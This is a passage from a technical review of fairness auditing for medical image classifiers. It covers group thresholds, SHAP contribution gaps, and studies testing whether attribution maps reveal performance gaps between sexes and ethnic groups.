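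Label errors can also create a gap. Wrong labels in the test data make correct predictions count as errors, as with the dust spots that graders of EyePACS photographs had labeled as hemorrhages. A model trained on wrong labels learns to make real errors.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested the effect of errors in training labels across eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a characteristic such as sex, age or race. In each, they relabeled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a network could identify a patient's group from the image alone. Where a separate classifier did so with an AUROC below 0.9, there was no significant loss. Above 0.9, the mislabeled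 group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify.

Their explanation is that a model's prediction for an image x is a weighted mixture of what it has learned about each group a:

P(ill | x) = Σₐ P(ill | x, a) × P(a | x)

If the image reveals little about the group, the weights P(a | x) are about the same for everyone, and the correct labels in one group dilute the wrong ones in the other. If the image clearly reveals the group, nearly all the weight falls on one term, and the model can learn a separate, stricter standard for the mislabeled group. The model could then respond to the same lesions in everyone but require more of them before flagging someone in that group. Jones and Glocker did not make maps to check this, but the stricter standard would be hard to see in a normalised map.

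### Separate thresholds as a remedy

If the only problem is a shift in scores, a separate threshold for each group can solve it. In the invented example, raising Group B's threshold from 1.5 to 2 gives both groups a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 7%. The model doesn't need retraining, and its ranking of patients within each group stays the same. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, automates the choice by searching for the group thresholds that bring the error rates closest together while keeping overall accuracy at no less than 96% of its original level.

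With real data, the August version of the study by Lotfinia and colleagues found median race differences of 17.7 points in sensitivity and 24.5 points in the false positive rate. Separate thresholds only partly reduced these differences, by medians of 7.5 and 6.9 points, and left AUROC differences unchanged. The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiment used the flawed pooled groups and the November revision omits it.

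One objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people with the same score differently. With thresholds of 1.5 and 2, a person with a score of 1.8 is referred in Group A but not in Group B. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such thresholds mainly equalize error rates between groups, and that treating similar individuals alike requires further constraints. In this example, however, the same score means a different risk in each group. If 10% of each group is ill, a person with a score of 1.8 has a 35% chance of being ill in Group A and a 17% chance in Group B. The objection is stronger when a score already means the same risk in every group, because people in one group must then be at higher risk than people in the other to be referred.

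Equalizing error rates can also make a flag imply a different chance of illness in each group. Suppose the adjusted model has a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 7% in both groups, but 10% of Group A is ill and 30% of Group B. A flagged person would then have a 53% chance of being ill in Group A and an 82% chance in Group B. Differences in prevalence of this size are realistic. In the retinopathy study, 16.5% of the photographs from Asian patients showed disease, compared with 45.5% of those from patients of Indian origin. Sufficiency is the requirement that a decision imply the same chance of illness in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that adjusting decisions after training does not generally preserve sufficiency. The paper offers a method that does, but only if the groups' achievable combinations of error rates overlap. A hospital may therefore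 have to choose between equal error rates and flags that imply the same chance of illness in every group.

Separate thresholds also work poorly when the model ranks patients less accurately in one group, as in the retinopathy study. In the invented group with fainter disease and an AUROC of 0.83, lowering the threshold to 0.85 raises sensitivity to 69%, the same as in Group A, but it also raises the false positive rate to 20%, compared with 7% in Group A. To equalize both rates at these levels, the hospital would have to make Group A's results worse on purpose, for example by flagging some healthy people in Group A at random. Jones and Glocker cite this "levelling down" as a reason that methods for group fairness may do harm in practice. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes one of the methods that do this by design. It replaces some of the model's predictions with the group's average rate of illness,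 which sacrifices performance for one group.

The hospital must also know each patient's group when it makes the decision, and it needs enough diagnosed patients in every group to set the thresholds reliably. Even then, the adjustment may do little. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined fixes that a hospital can apply to an early warning score controlled by an outside vendor. Fitting a separate correction for each group gave essentially the same results as a single correction for everyone, at least in the groups with plenty of data. That would make sense if a given score already meant much the same in each of those groups, leaving no shift to correct.

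Finally, any errors in the diagnoses used to set thresholds also affect the thresholds. If graders have missed disease more often in one group, sensitivity that is measured as equal across groups is actually unequal. Jones and colleagues argue that different causes can look identical in the data and still need different remedies. Resampling may help if the groups differ only in how common the disease is. For unfair differences in how the disease appears, they know of no general solution except collecting better data. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct wrong labels, so someone has to relabel the images.

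## Can matching contributions guarantee matching decisions?

Normalised maps discard the strength of the evidence and any evidence against the condition, so they can match across groups while scores differ. If an auditor keeps this information, matching contributions guarantee that the groups' average scores match, but they do not guarantee equal error rates, which depend on how many people score above the threshold.

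### From contributions to average scores

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, prove the result for networks whose final layer is linear. As in the simple design from the retinopathy example, such a network multiplies each internal feature zₖ (there, the average of a feature grid) by a weight wₖ and adds up the products, plus a constant b. The contribution of feature k is φₖ = wₖzₖ. The derivation averages the score over the ill people in one group, does the same for all ill people, and subtracts:

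1. Average score of the group's ill people = b + Σₖ (their average φₖ)
2. Average score of all ill people = b + Σₖ (their average φₖ)
3. Score gap = Σₖ (contribution gap for feature k)

The constant disappears in the subtraction, and the same steps work for healthy people. If every contribution gap is zero, the score gap must be zero too.

The retinopathy study used a ResNet-50, which in its standard form ends in a layer of this kind. If the network's average score for diseased eyes was lower in one ethnic group than overall, then at least one average contribution was also lower in that group, even if the maps looked similar.

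Positive and negative gaps can offset each other in the sum, so the score gap can be smaller than the contribution gaps but never larger than their total size:

|score gap| ≤ Σₖ |contribution gap for feature k|

The cancellation ratio measures how much of that total disappears in the sum:

C = 1 − |score gap| / Σₖ |contribution gap for feature k|

A ratio of 0 means that nothing cancels, and a ratio of 1 means that everything does.

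The final layer does not have to be linear if the auditor uses SHAP, because SHAP contributions add up to the output of any model. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses this property to split a gap in average scores among a model's input features.

### Equal averages, unequal errors

Suppose ill patients' scores average 2 in both Group A and Group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in Group A and 2 in Group B. This could happen if the disease looks similar across Group A but ranges from very faint to very obvious in Group B. With a threshold of 1, the model flags 84% of ill patients in Group A and 69% in Group B. With a threshold of 3, it flags 16% and 31%, so it now misses more of the ill patients in Group A. The average contributions can be identical in both groups at either threshold.

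*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows this weakness in methods for training fair classifiers. Some limit the gap in average scores because an average is easier to optimize than the share of people above a threshold. Adding a constant to everyone's score leaves that gap unchanged but can change the gap in decisions, just as moving the threshold did in the example. A flexible model can also satisfy the limit by changing a few scores a lot. In a group of 100 people, raising one person's score by 50 points raises the average by half a point but changes at most one decision. When Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from an income dataset, tightening the limit did not change the decision gap of the most flexible ones.

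Matching the whole distribution of contributions gives a stronger guarantee than matching only the averages. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that if two groups have the same joint distribution of SHAP contributions, they have the same distribution of model outputs. The model will then flag the same share of each group at any threshold. This is demographic parity, but error rates can still differ between the groups.

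The same proof, applied separately to ill people and to healthy people, guarantees equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. But an auditor who knows who is ill can detect a gap by counting the errors directly. The contributions are then useful only for finding the source of the gap.

Mougan and colleagues test for matching distributions by training a second classifier to predict people's group from their contributions. If the distributions match, its AUROC will be 0.5, but an AUROC of 0.5 does not prove that they match. Their experiments used logistic regression, which detects contributions that tend to be higher in one group. In the example with equal averages and unequal spread, its AUROC would be about 0.5, despite the 15-point gap in sensitivity.

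### Equal scores from unequal contributions

Conversely, a model can give two groups the same average score for different reasons. In this invented example, the groups have equal numbers of ill people and the constant is zero.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, average contribution | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 2, average contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All ill people | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
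| Gap for Group 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap for Group 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In each group, the contribution gaps have a total size of 1 and the score gap is 0. The cancellation ratio is therefore 1 − 0/1 = 1, so the contribution gaps cancel completely.

Biases that cancel on average can still harm individuals. The SHAP guide simulates a lender whose female and male customers are equally likely to default. The lender's records understate how often women default, which makes women look safer, but they also understate women's job histories, which makes them look riskier. The two errors roughly offset, so women and men have similar average scores. But the model learns the first error through a proxy, a brand-purchase score that tends to be higher for women. Women who do not buy from that brand get the penalty for job history without the offsetting benefit, so their credit scores are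 lower than they should be.

Training a model for equal outcomes can produce this kind of offset. For *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on one synthetic and six real datasets, including data on income, credit default and reoffending. They paired similar people from different groups and compared their SHAP contributions. Three standard training methods brought the groups' shares of positive predictions closer together, but the explanations remained different, and they became different in two datasets where they had been fairly similar. The networks had learned to favor the disadvantaged group on the protected attribute, such as sex or race, which offset the other group's advantage in the rest of the data.

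Wang and colleagues also did the reverse and trained networks to give similar people similar explanations. On average, this reduced the gap in positive predictions from 19 to 12 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), which introduced their measure of explanation similarity, likewise found that outcomes became more equal. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, where the explanations became almost indistinguishable but the gap between African American defendants and others rose from 24 to 26 points.

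Explanations can match while decisions differ partly because the method compares similar people. If one group has more recorded arrests, a model can give every arrest the same weight and still predict reoffending more often in that group. The similarity measure is also a p-value from a test on only 100 pairs, so a value near 1 means that the test found no difference, though one may still exist.

Cancellation also depends on how the model divides its evidence into features. Combining the first two features in the table would give both groups contributions of (1, 1), removing the gaps without changing the scores. This matters for image networks because their internal features usually have no obvious meaning. A doctor who could question a lender's use of job history would struggle to judge a gap in internal feature 212.

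### Training a network to equalize contributions

Özbulak and colleagues tested whether a penalty on contribution gaps makes a network's errors more equal. One task was to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, with women and men as the groups. The other was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in Asian, Black and White patients. They adapted DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and gave it a linear final layer. In the combined version, training minimized

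prediction error + λ₁ × output penalty + λ₂ × contribution gap

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. They used three existing output penalties, all designed to promote equalized odds, and trained networks with each one alone and with the contribution penalty added. Repeating this for many penalty strengths, and for five data splits or random seeds per task, produced 960 models.

The table compares the selected models with and without the contribution penalty. The equalized odds difference, in percentage points, summarizes how much sensitivity and the false positive rate differ between groups. The last column shows the approximate gap in average scores, calculated by multiplying the reported total contribution gap by one minus the cancellation ratio.

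| Task and output penalty | Equalized odds difference | Cancellation ratio | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, MeanEodd | 5.52 → 4.20 | 0.74 → 0.35 | 0.113 → 0.116 |
| Skin lesions, Fairret | 5.90 → 3.79 | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.169 → 0.146 |
| Skin lesions, DiffEodd | 5.99 → 3.67 | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.085 → 0.121 |
| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 8.30 → 6.09 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.080 → 0.029 |
| Glaucoma, Fairret | 8.34 → 7.17 | 0.68 → 0.29 | 0.093 → 0.069 |
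| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 7.20 → 6.55 | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.047 → 0.028 |

The equalized odds difference was 9.0% to 38.7% lower with the contribution penalty. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, changed by at most 0.4 points. Cancellation fell in every comparison, and the total contribution gap fell by 42.5% to 82.0%.

Part of the fall in contribution gaps could come from a change of scale. Halving every weight and the constant would halve the contribution gaps without changing any decision at a 50% threshold. But it would also leave the cancellation ratio unchanged, so scale alone cannot explain why cancellation fell.

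For skin lesions, the gap between the groups' average scores grew in two of the three comparisons, even though the errors became more equal. Closer average scores therefore cannot explain the improvement in those two cases. The penalty may have changed the spread of the scores, or the improvement may come from how the researchers selected the models.

Özbulak and colleagues selected models in a way that favored the contribution penalty. Among models with nearly the best balanced accuracy, they picked the one with the smallest equalized odds difference, and they used the test data to choose both the settings and the threshold. Each output penalty alone had five settings to choose from, while each combination with the contribution penalty had 25. If the settings differed only by random noise, the best of 25 would still beat the best of five by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The paper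 also compares the whole trade-off between balanced accuracy and equalized odds at a fixed threshold. The combinations did better in all six cases, by 1.5% to 10.6%, but again had five times as many settings. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of attempts and choose among them on separate data.

The glaucoma test set is also small, with 900 people. The images come from *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a collection with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients. In the test set, roughly 160 people in each group have glaucoma. If the true sensitivity were 78% in all three groups, the highest and lowest observed values would still differ by about 6 points on average, close to the differences in the table.

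Two tasks are too few to show that the method works generally, and the equation is exact only with a linear final layer. SHAP could supply contributions for other networks, but Wang and colleagues found it too slow to use during training. They used gradients instead, which do not generally add up to the score.

### When equal contributions are the wrong goal

If a disease tends to be more severe in one group, a network may have to treat equally ill patients differently to make average contributions equal. Suppose a lesion's contribution equals its severity, which averages 3 among ill patients in Group A and 2 in Group B. The network could equalize the averages by adding one point to the contribution for everyone in Group B. A Group B patient with a severity of 2 would then get the same contribution as a Group A patient with a severity of 3.

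Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, make this objection to a stricter requirement, that a network's internal features have the same distribution in every group. They argue that even if the requirement applies only among people with the same diagnosis, it can erase real differences in how a disease appears. They also argue that a model should be less confident for a group whose images are harder to read, for example because breast tissue obscures more of the image. They conclude that matching features is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, although they accept that a mild penalty may help. The experiment's penalty is milder than the requirement they criticize, since it compares only averages and allows some difference to remain.

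The glaucoma data show why the choice is difficult. The network's input is a map of retinal nerve fiber layer thickness, and Luo and colleagues found that this layer is thinner in Black patients. If it is thinner because their glaucoma is more advanced, a penalty on contribution gaps discourages the network from using a real sign of disease. If it is also thinner in healthy Black people, the penalty might prevent false alarms. It is impossible to tell these cases apart from the contributions alone. The SHAP guide makes the same point about income, where a gap in contributions looks the same whether women earn less or the lender's records understate what they earn.

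Equal average scores can also conflict with calibration, which requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 30% be ill. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for scores expressed as probabilities. Suppose that in each of two groups, healthy people have an average score of x and ill people an average score of y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its share of ill people. If 50% of one group is ill, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so x = 1 − y. If 60% of the other is ill, then 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6, so 0.4x = 0.6(1 − y) = 0.6x. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. The proof does not apply directly to the experiment, which equalized scores before converting them to probabilities, but the glaucoma data do have unequal shares of ill people, from 47.4% of Asian patients to 61.4% of Black patients.

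A hospital that mainly wants equal error rates can train for them without restricting contributions. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a penalty that targets the groups whose scores deviate most relative to the decision threshold at each training step. The penalty reduced differences in error rates on two medical imaging datasets with minimal effect on AUROC. The network can still use different evidence when a disease looks different across groups, but the penalty would not apply to offsetting biases like those in the lending simulation.

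## When have explanations shown a gap between groups?

Explanations have revealed unequal treatment in several studies. The most convincing is an experiment in which the researchers created the bias themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should show. Studies of real patients are harder to interpret because the cause of the gap is unknown.

### A bias planted in synthetic brain scans

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming a template of an average brain. Each scan had its own overall shape. In 1,000 of them, the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain, had an additional deformation that represented a disease. The network's task was to tell the diseased scans from the healthy ones.

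To plant a bias, the researchers added a second deformation to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. A network could use it as a shortcut. One version of the dataset had this deformation right next to the disease region, and another had it in the opposite half of the brain. A third version contained the same simulated people without the second deformation, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the planted bias.

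The networks used the second deformation as a shortcut for detecting disease. When it was far from the disease region, they detected 90% of the diseased scans that had it and 73% of those that did not. They also wrongly flagged 19% of the healthy scans with the deformation and 9% of those without. Compared with the version that had no planted bias, the sensitivity gap was about 17 points for the distant deformation and 22 points for the nearby one. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the bias (87% to 88%) than without it (85%), because the shortcut also worked in the test data.

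Stanley and colleagues made maps with SmoothGrad, which calculates how strongly each point in a scan affects the score and averages the result over several noisy copies of the scan. They averaged the maps of ten correctly classified scans from each group and measured how much of the total intensity fell in the planted region. That region stood out clearly, and its share of the intensity was higher than in maps from networks trained without the bias.

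They then tried three remedies. Reweighing gives extra weight in training to underrepresented combinations, such as diseased scans without the second deformation. It removed almost all of the gap, and the planted region's share of the map fell to about normal. Unlearning trains the network until its internal features no longer reveal which scans have the second deformation. It left sensitivity gaps of about 12 points for the nearby deformation and 5 points for the distant one, and the planted region still stood out on the maps.

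The third remedy, a separate network for each group, also brought the planted region's share back to about normal. But in the version with the nearby deformation, these networks detected 93% of the diseased scans in one group and 72% in the other. The deformation was no longer the cause, since separate networks had a similar gap (93% and 71%) in the version without it. Stanley and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which were mostly diseased scans for one network and mostly healthy scans for the other, a cause that has no location in the brain. An auditor who checked only the planted region would have approved a pair of networks with a 21-point gap in sensitivity.

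### How much of the map is inside the lungs?

Images from real patients have no planted region to check, but an auditor can measure how much of a map falls on the organ where the disease occurs. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) did this for a network that detects pneumonia. The test set had 1,000 chest X-rays, with 250 pneumonia cases and 250 other cases for each sex, so differences in prevalence could not affect the comparison.

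The network's AUROC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. With a shared threshold, it detected nearly the same number of pneumonia cases in men (205) and women (200), but it raised more false alarms among women (73) than men (55).

Haupt and colleagues used Grad-CAM to map the evidence for whichever answer the network gave. Two segmentation programs outlined the lungs in each X-ray, and a physician on the team inspected every outline. The measure is then

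in-lung share = map activation inside the lungs / total map activation

| X-rays | Men | Women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| True positives | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| True negatives | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| False positives | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |
| False negatives | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

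Overall, more of the activation was outside the lungs in women's X-rays, as one would expect if the network relied more on irrelevant parts of the image for women. The link to the extra false positives is less certain. The difference was largest among false positives, but there were only 128 of them and the interval includes zero. If the true difference is 6.9 points, Haupt and colleagues would have needed about one and a half times as many to exclude zero.

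The in-lung share was also lower for women among true positives, although the network detected pneumonia about equally well in both sexes, so a lower share does not always go with worse performance. The share differed much more by outcome than by sex. It was 42% to 49% for false positives and 58% to 72% for all other outcomes. Women had more false positives, which also lowers their overall average, but only by about 0.8 points, as calculated from the figures above.

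Body size could explain some of the remaining difference. If a map spread its activation evenly over the whole image, its in-lung share would equal the share of the image that the lungs occupy. If the lungs filled 40% of the image for men and 36% for women, this uninformative map would produce a 4-point difference. The measure does not correct for this, but an auditor could by comparing each map's in-lung share with the lungs' share of that image.

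Haupt and colleagues call their result "hypothesis-generating". They warn that an in-lung share of 60% does not mean that 60% of the decision came from the lungs, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and activation can spill over onto ribs and image borders. They suggest that breast shadows, other soft tissue or body build may have contributed to the performance gap, but they did not test any of these.

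They also retrained the network to reduce the gap, using equal numbers of each combination of sex and diagnosis and discouraging features that reveal a patient's sex. False positives fell to 69 among women but rose to 63 among men. The retrained network detected 215 cases in men and 201 in women, so the sensitivity gap grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, although its interval still includes zero. The paper reports in-lung shares only for the original network, so it is unclear whether the maps became more alike as the false positive rates did.

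### From a difference to its cause

Researchers had suspected before this study that breast shadows cause the performance gap between the sexes. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the idea by cropping out the lower two fifths of each chest X-ray, which left only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. For pneumothorax, networks did better on men in the NIH collection, from which Haupt and colleagues' images also come, but better on women in the CheXpert collection. If breast tissue were the main cause, the gap should favor the same sex in both.

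Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the pneumothorax gap to chest drains. They grouped X-rays by similarity in the network's internal features, rather than using maps, and compared the groups with the best and worst predictions. In the worst groups, patients with pneumothorax were less likely than average to have a drain, while patients without it were more likely to have one. The network's confidence that a patient had pneumothorax was higher when the image showed a drain, whatever the patient's sex or true diagnosis.

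Men and women differ in how often they have drains. In the NIH collection, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had one, compared with 42.8% of women, which makes pneumothorax easier to detect in men. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with pneumothorax, but 23.0% of men without it had one, compared with 14.7% of women, which makes false alarms more likely for men. This fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. When Olesen and colleagues balanced a CheXpert test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

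Attribution maps could well have revealed the drain shortcut, but probably not the gap it caused. If the network responds to drains in the same way in everyone, a man and a woman with drains would have similar maps. The gap arises because drains are not equally common in men and women, so an auditor who spots the shortcut on a map still has to count how many people in each group have drains. Measuring the share of activation inside the lungs might even hide the problem, since much of a chest drain lies over the lungs in an X-ray and activation there would count as being in the right place.

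Olesen and colleagues used the same method to find a shortcut that nobody had suspected. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they looked through X-rays from the groups where the model performed best and worst, and noticed the cables of heart monitors. They then labeled 100 X-rays from each group for cables. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the X-rays in the worst group had cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, 50% in the worst group had them, compared with 99% in the best.

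### Finding a bias is easier than measuring it

Maps can also help when the auditor has a specific suspicion. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that distinguished doctors from nurses in photographs from a search engine. The maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers balanced the training photographs and retrained the network, it did better on a balanced test set, and its maps highlighted white coats, short sleeves and stethoscopes.

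In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether such maps also indicate how large a bias is. They trained five networks on photographs of doctors and nurses, varying the proportions of men and women. For each network, they examined 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

| Doctors in training (nurses had the reverse ratio) | Accuracy gap in points | Maps highlighting gendered features | Wrong predictions among those maps |
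|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% | 19 of 38 |
| Three men to one woman | 3.7 | 20% | 13 of 40 |
| Equal numbers | 2.0 | 16% | 7 of 32 |
| One man to three women | 9.2 | 18% | 8 of 36 |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% | 14 of 38 |

The accuracy gap varied from 2.0 to 25.9 points, but the share of suspicious maps varied only from 16% to 20%. Even the network with balanced training data often produced maps of faces, so an auditor without a balanced network for comparison could easily have concluded that it was badly biased. The number of wrong predictions among the suspicious maps was more informative, but an auditor needs the correct answers to count them.

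### Similar maps, different performance

Other studies have found performance gaps without a clear difference in the regions the maps highlight. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained networks on brain scans from equal numbers of women and men of similar ages. The networks detected 84% of Alzheimer's cases in women and 71% in men, and the AUROC was 0.95 for women and 0.86 for men. Clinical tests showed little difference in severity between the sexes, and the average maps for women and men looked much the same.

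The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the network's score backward through its layers and divides it among the points of the scan, so that the total equals the score. Klingenberg and colleagues kept these totals, which the retinopathy study did not. They added up the relevance in each brain region and divided it by the region's volume. The regions ranked in nearly the same order for both sexes, with areas such as the hippocampus near the top, but the values were consistently higher for women. Since the total equals the score, the higher values mostly reflect the higher scores the networks gave women with Alzheimer's, and don't explain why those scores were higher.

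Relevance varied more between men than between women, which is a possible clue. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 10% to 30% larger for men across the brain regions. Klingenberg and colleagues point to other research suggesting that Alzheimer's takes more varied forms in men, which could make it harder to detect. But a lower mean also raises this coefficient. If the standard deviation were the same for both sexes and the men's mean were 20% lower, the coefficient would be 25% larger for men. Men's lower scores could therefore account for part of the difference.

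Anatomical measures do not always show a gap either. Bel Bordes and Perotti (2024), in *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers*, reproduced networks whose error rates differed by sex and age. For 574 correct detections in the NIH collection, they compared maps from four methods with boxes marking the disease. The maps were about equally accurate across groups. With so few annotated images, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also could not cover false positives, because there is no disease to draw a box around.

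Even when maps differ, the reason may not be the patients' demographic group. Ruga, Zumpano and colleagues (2026), in *Underrepresentation of Dark Skin Tone in Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested a skin lesion classifier on a separate collection of images of dark skin. Performance dropped significantly and the maps changed. They attribute this to the lack of dark skin in the training data, which is plausible, but the two collections may also differ in their cameras, lighting and types of lesion. To separate these causes, researchers would need images of light and dark skin taken under the same conditions.

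### Why the retinopathy study was a harder test

The synthetic brain experiment and the retinopathy study both averaged maps within each group and included only correctly classified images. The brain maps still revealed the bias, so these choices do not always prevent maps from doing so. But in the brain scans, the planted deformation was always in the same region, the researchers knew which region to measure, and they had unbiased networks for comparison. In the retinopathy study, lesions could be almost anywhere on the retina, the cause of the performance gap was unknown, and there was no unbiased network.

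The retinopathy study also compared whole maps, using a consistency score that counts shared background as agreement. Suppose a region gets 5% of the credit in one group's average map and 10% in the other's, while the rest is spread in the same proportions in both. Measuring that region alone would show that its share had doubled, but the consistency score Djoumessi and Berens used would still be 0.99 with base-2 logs.

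An anatomical measure would suit retinopathy better. Specialists could outline the lesions in each photograph, and an auditor could calculate the share of each map's credit that falls on them. The auditor could then average these shares instead of the maps, so lesions wouldn't have to line up between patients. Haupt and colleagues could compare lungs of different shapes in the same way. The auditor would still need finer maps and the cases the network missed.

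Such a measure could show that the network relied on something other than lesions more often in one ethnic group. But because it is a proportion, it would not show whether the lesions were fainter in one group.

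## Do auditors and clinicians spot a bias they were not told about?

Stanley and colleagues used maps to expose a planted bias in synthetic brain scans, but they already knew which region to measure. An auditor of a hospital's system usually doesn't know where to look. Researchers have therefore tested what happens when people see explanations without knowing what is wrong with the model. They have tested both people who judge whether a network is fit for use and people who make a diagnosis with a network's advice.

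### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray. To test whether explanations would warn her, they deliberately trained networks with this kind of fault to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or name dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

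They then checked whether each network used the signal by adding it to images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class and measuring how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a network as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They scored attribution maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the sound one.

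| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it, and for dogs the scores in the two cases are almost the same. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a highlighted tag that the network uses it. Tong and Kagal's maps of doctors and nurses raised a similar problem.

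With the blur, the maps of the faulty networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, so even an auditor who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it. (Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) A likely reason for the low scores is that a map shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that place matters. If a map highlights the background, the network could be responding to an object there, or to the background's brightness or sharpness. Some features that could reveal a patient's demographic group are properties like these, such as the hue that a clinic's camera gives its photographs.

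To imitate an auditor who has never thought of the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag. For hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation's maps had a similarity of 0.75, so the faulty network looked much like the sound one. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps clearly differed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal, but the lower scores are harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and an auditor with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

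The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. In the first, concept activation, the auditor supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a tag, and the method estimates how strongly the network's score for a class responds to that concept. It rarely raised false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. More tagged training images appear near the top, but only if the auditor chooses a tagged image to ask about.

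All three kinds of explanation therefore help people confirm a bias they already suspect more than they help people find a new one. Olesen and colleagues did discover an unsuspected bias involving heart monitor cables, but their method requires the true diagnoses.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The similarity scores do not measure what a person would conclude from the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants said whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, that the network might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table gives the median ratings.

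| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the concept scores gave the faulty network a median rating below the middle of the scale. The paper concludes that no method is effective without a warning. That is a little too strong, because unwarned people who saw maps or concept scores rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one. But a median of 3 means hesitation, and a hesitant hospital may still buy the system. People who saw influential training images gave both networks a 3, so the explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart.

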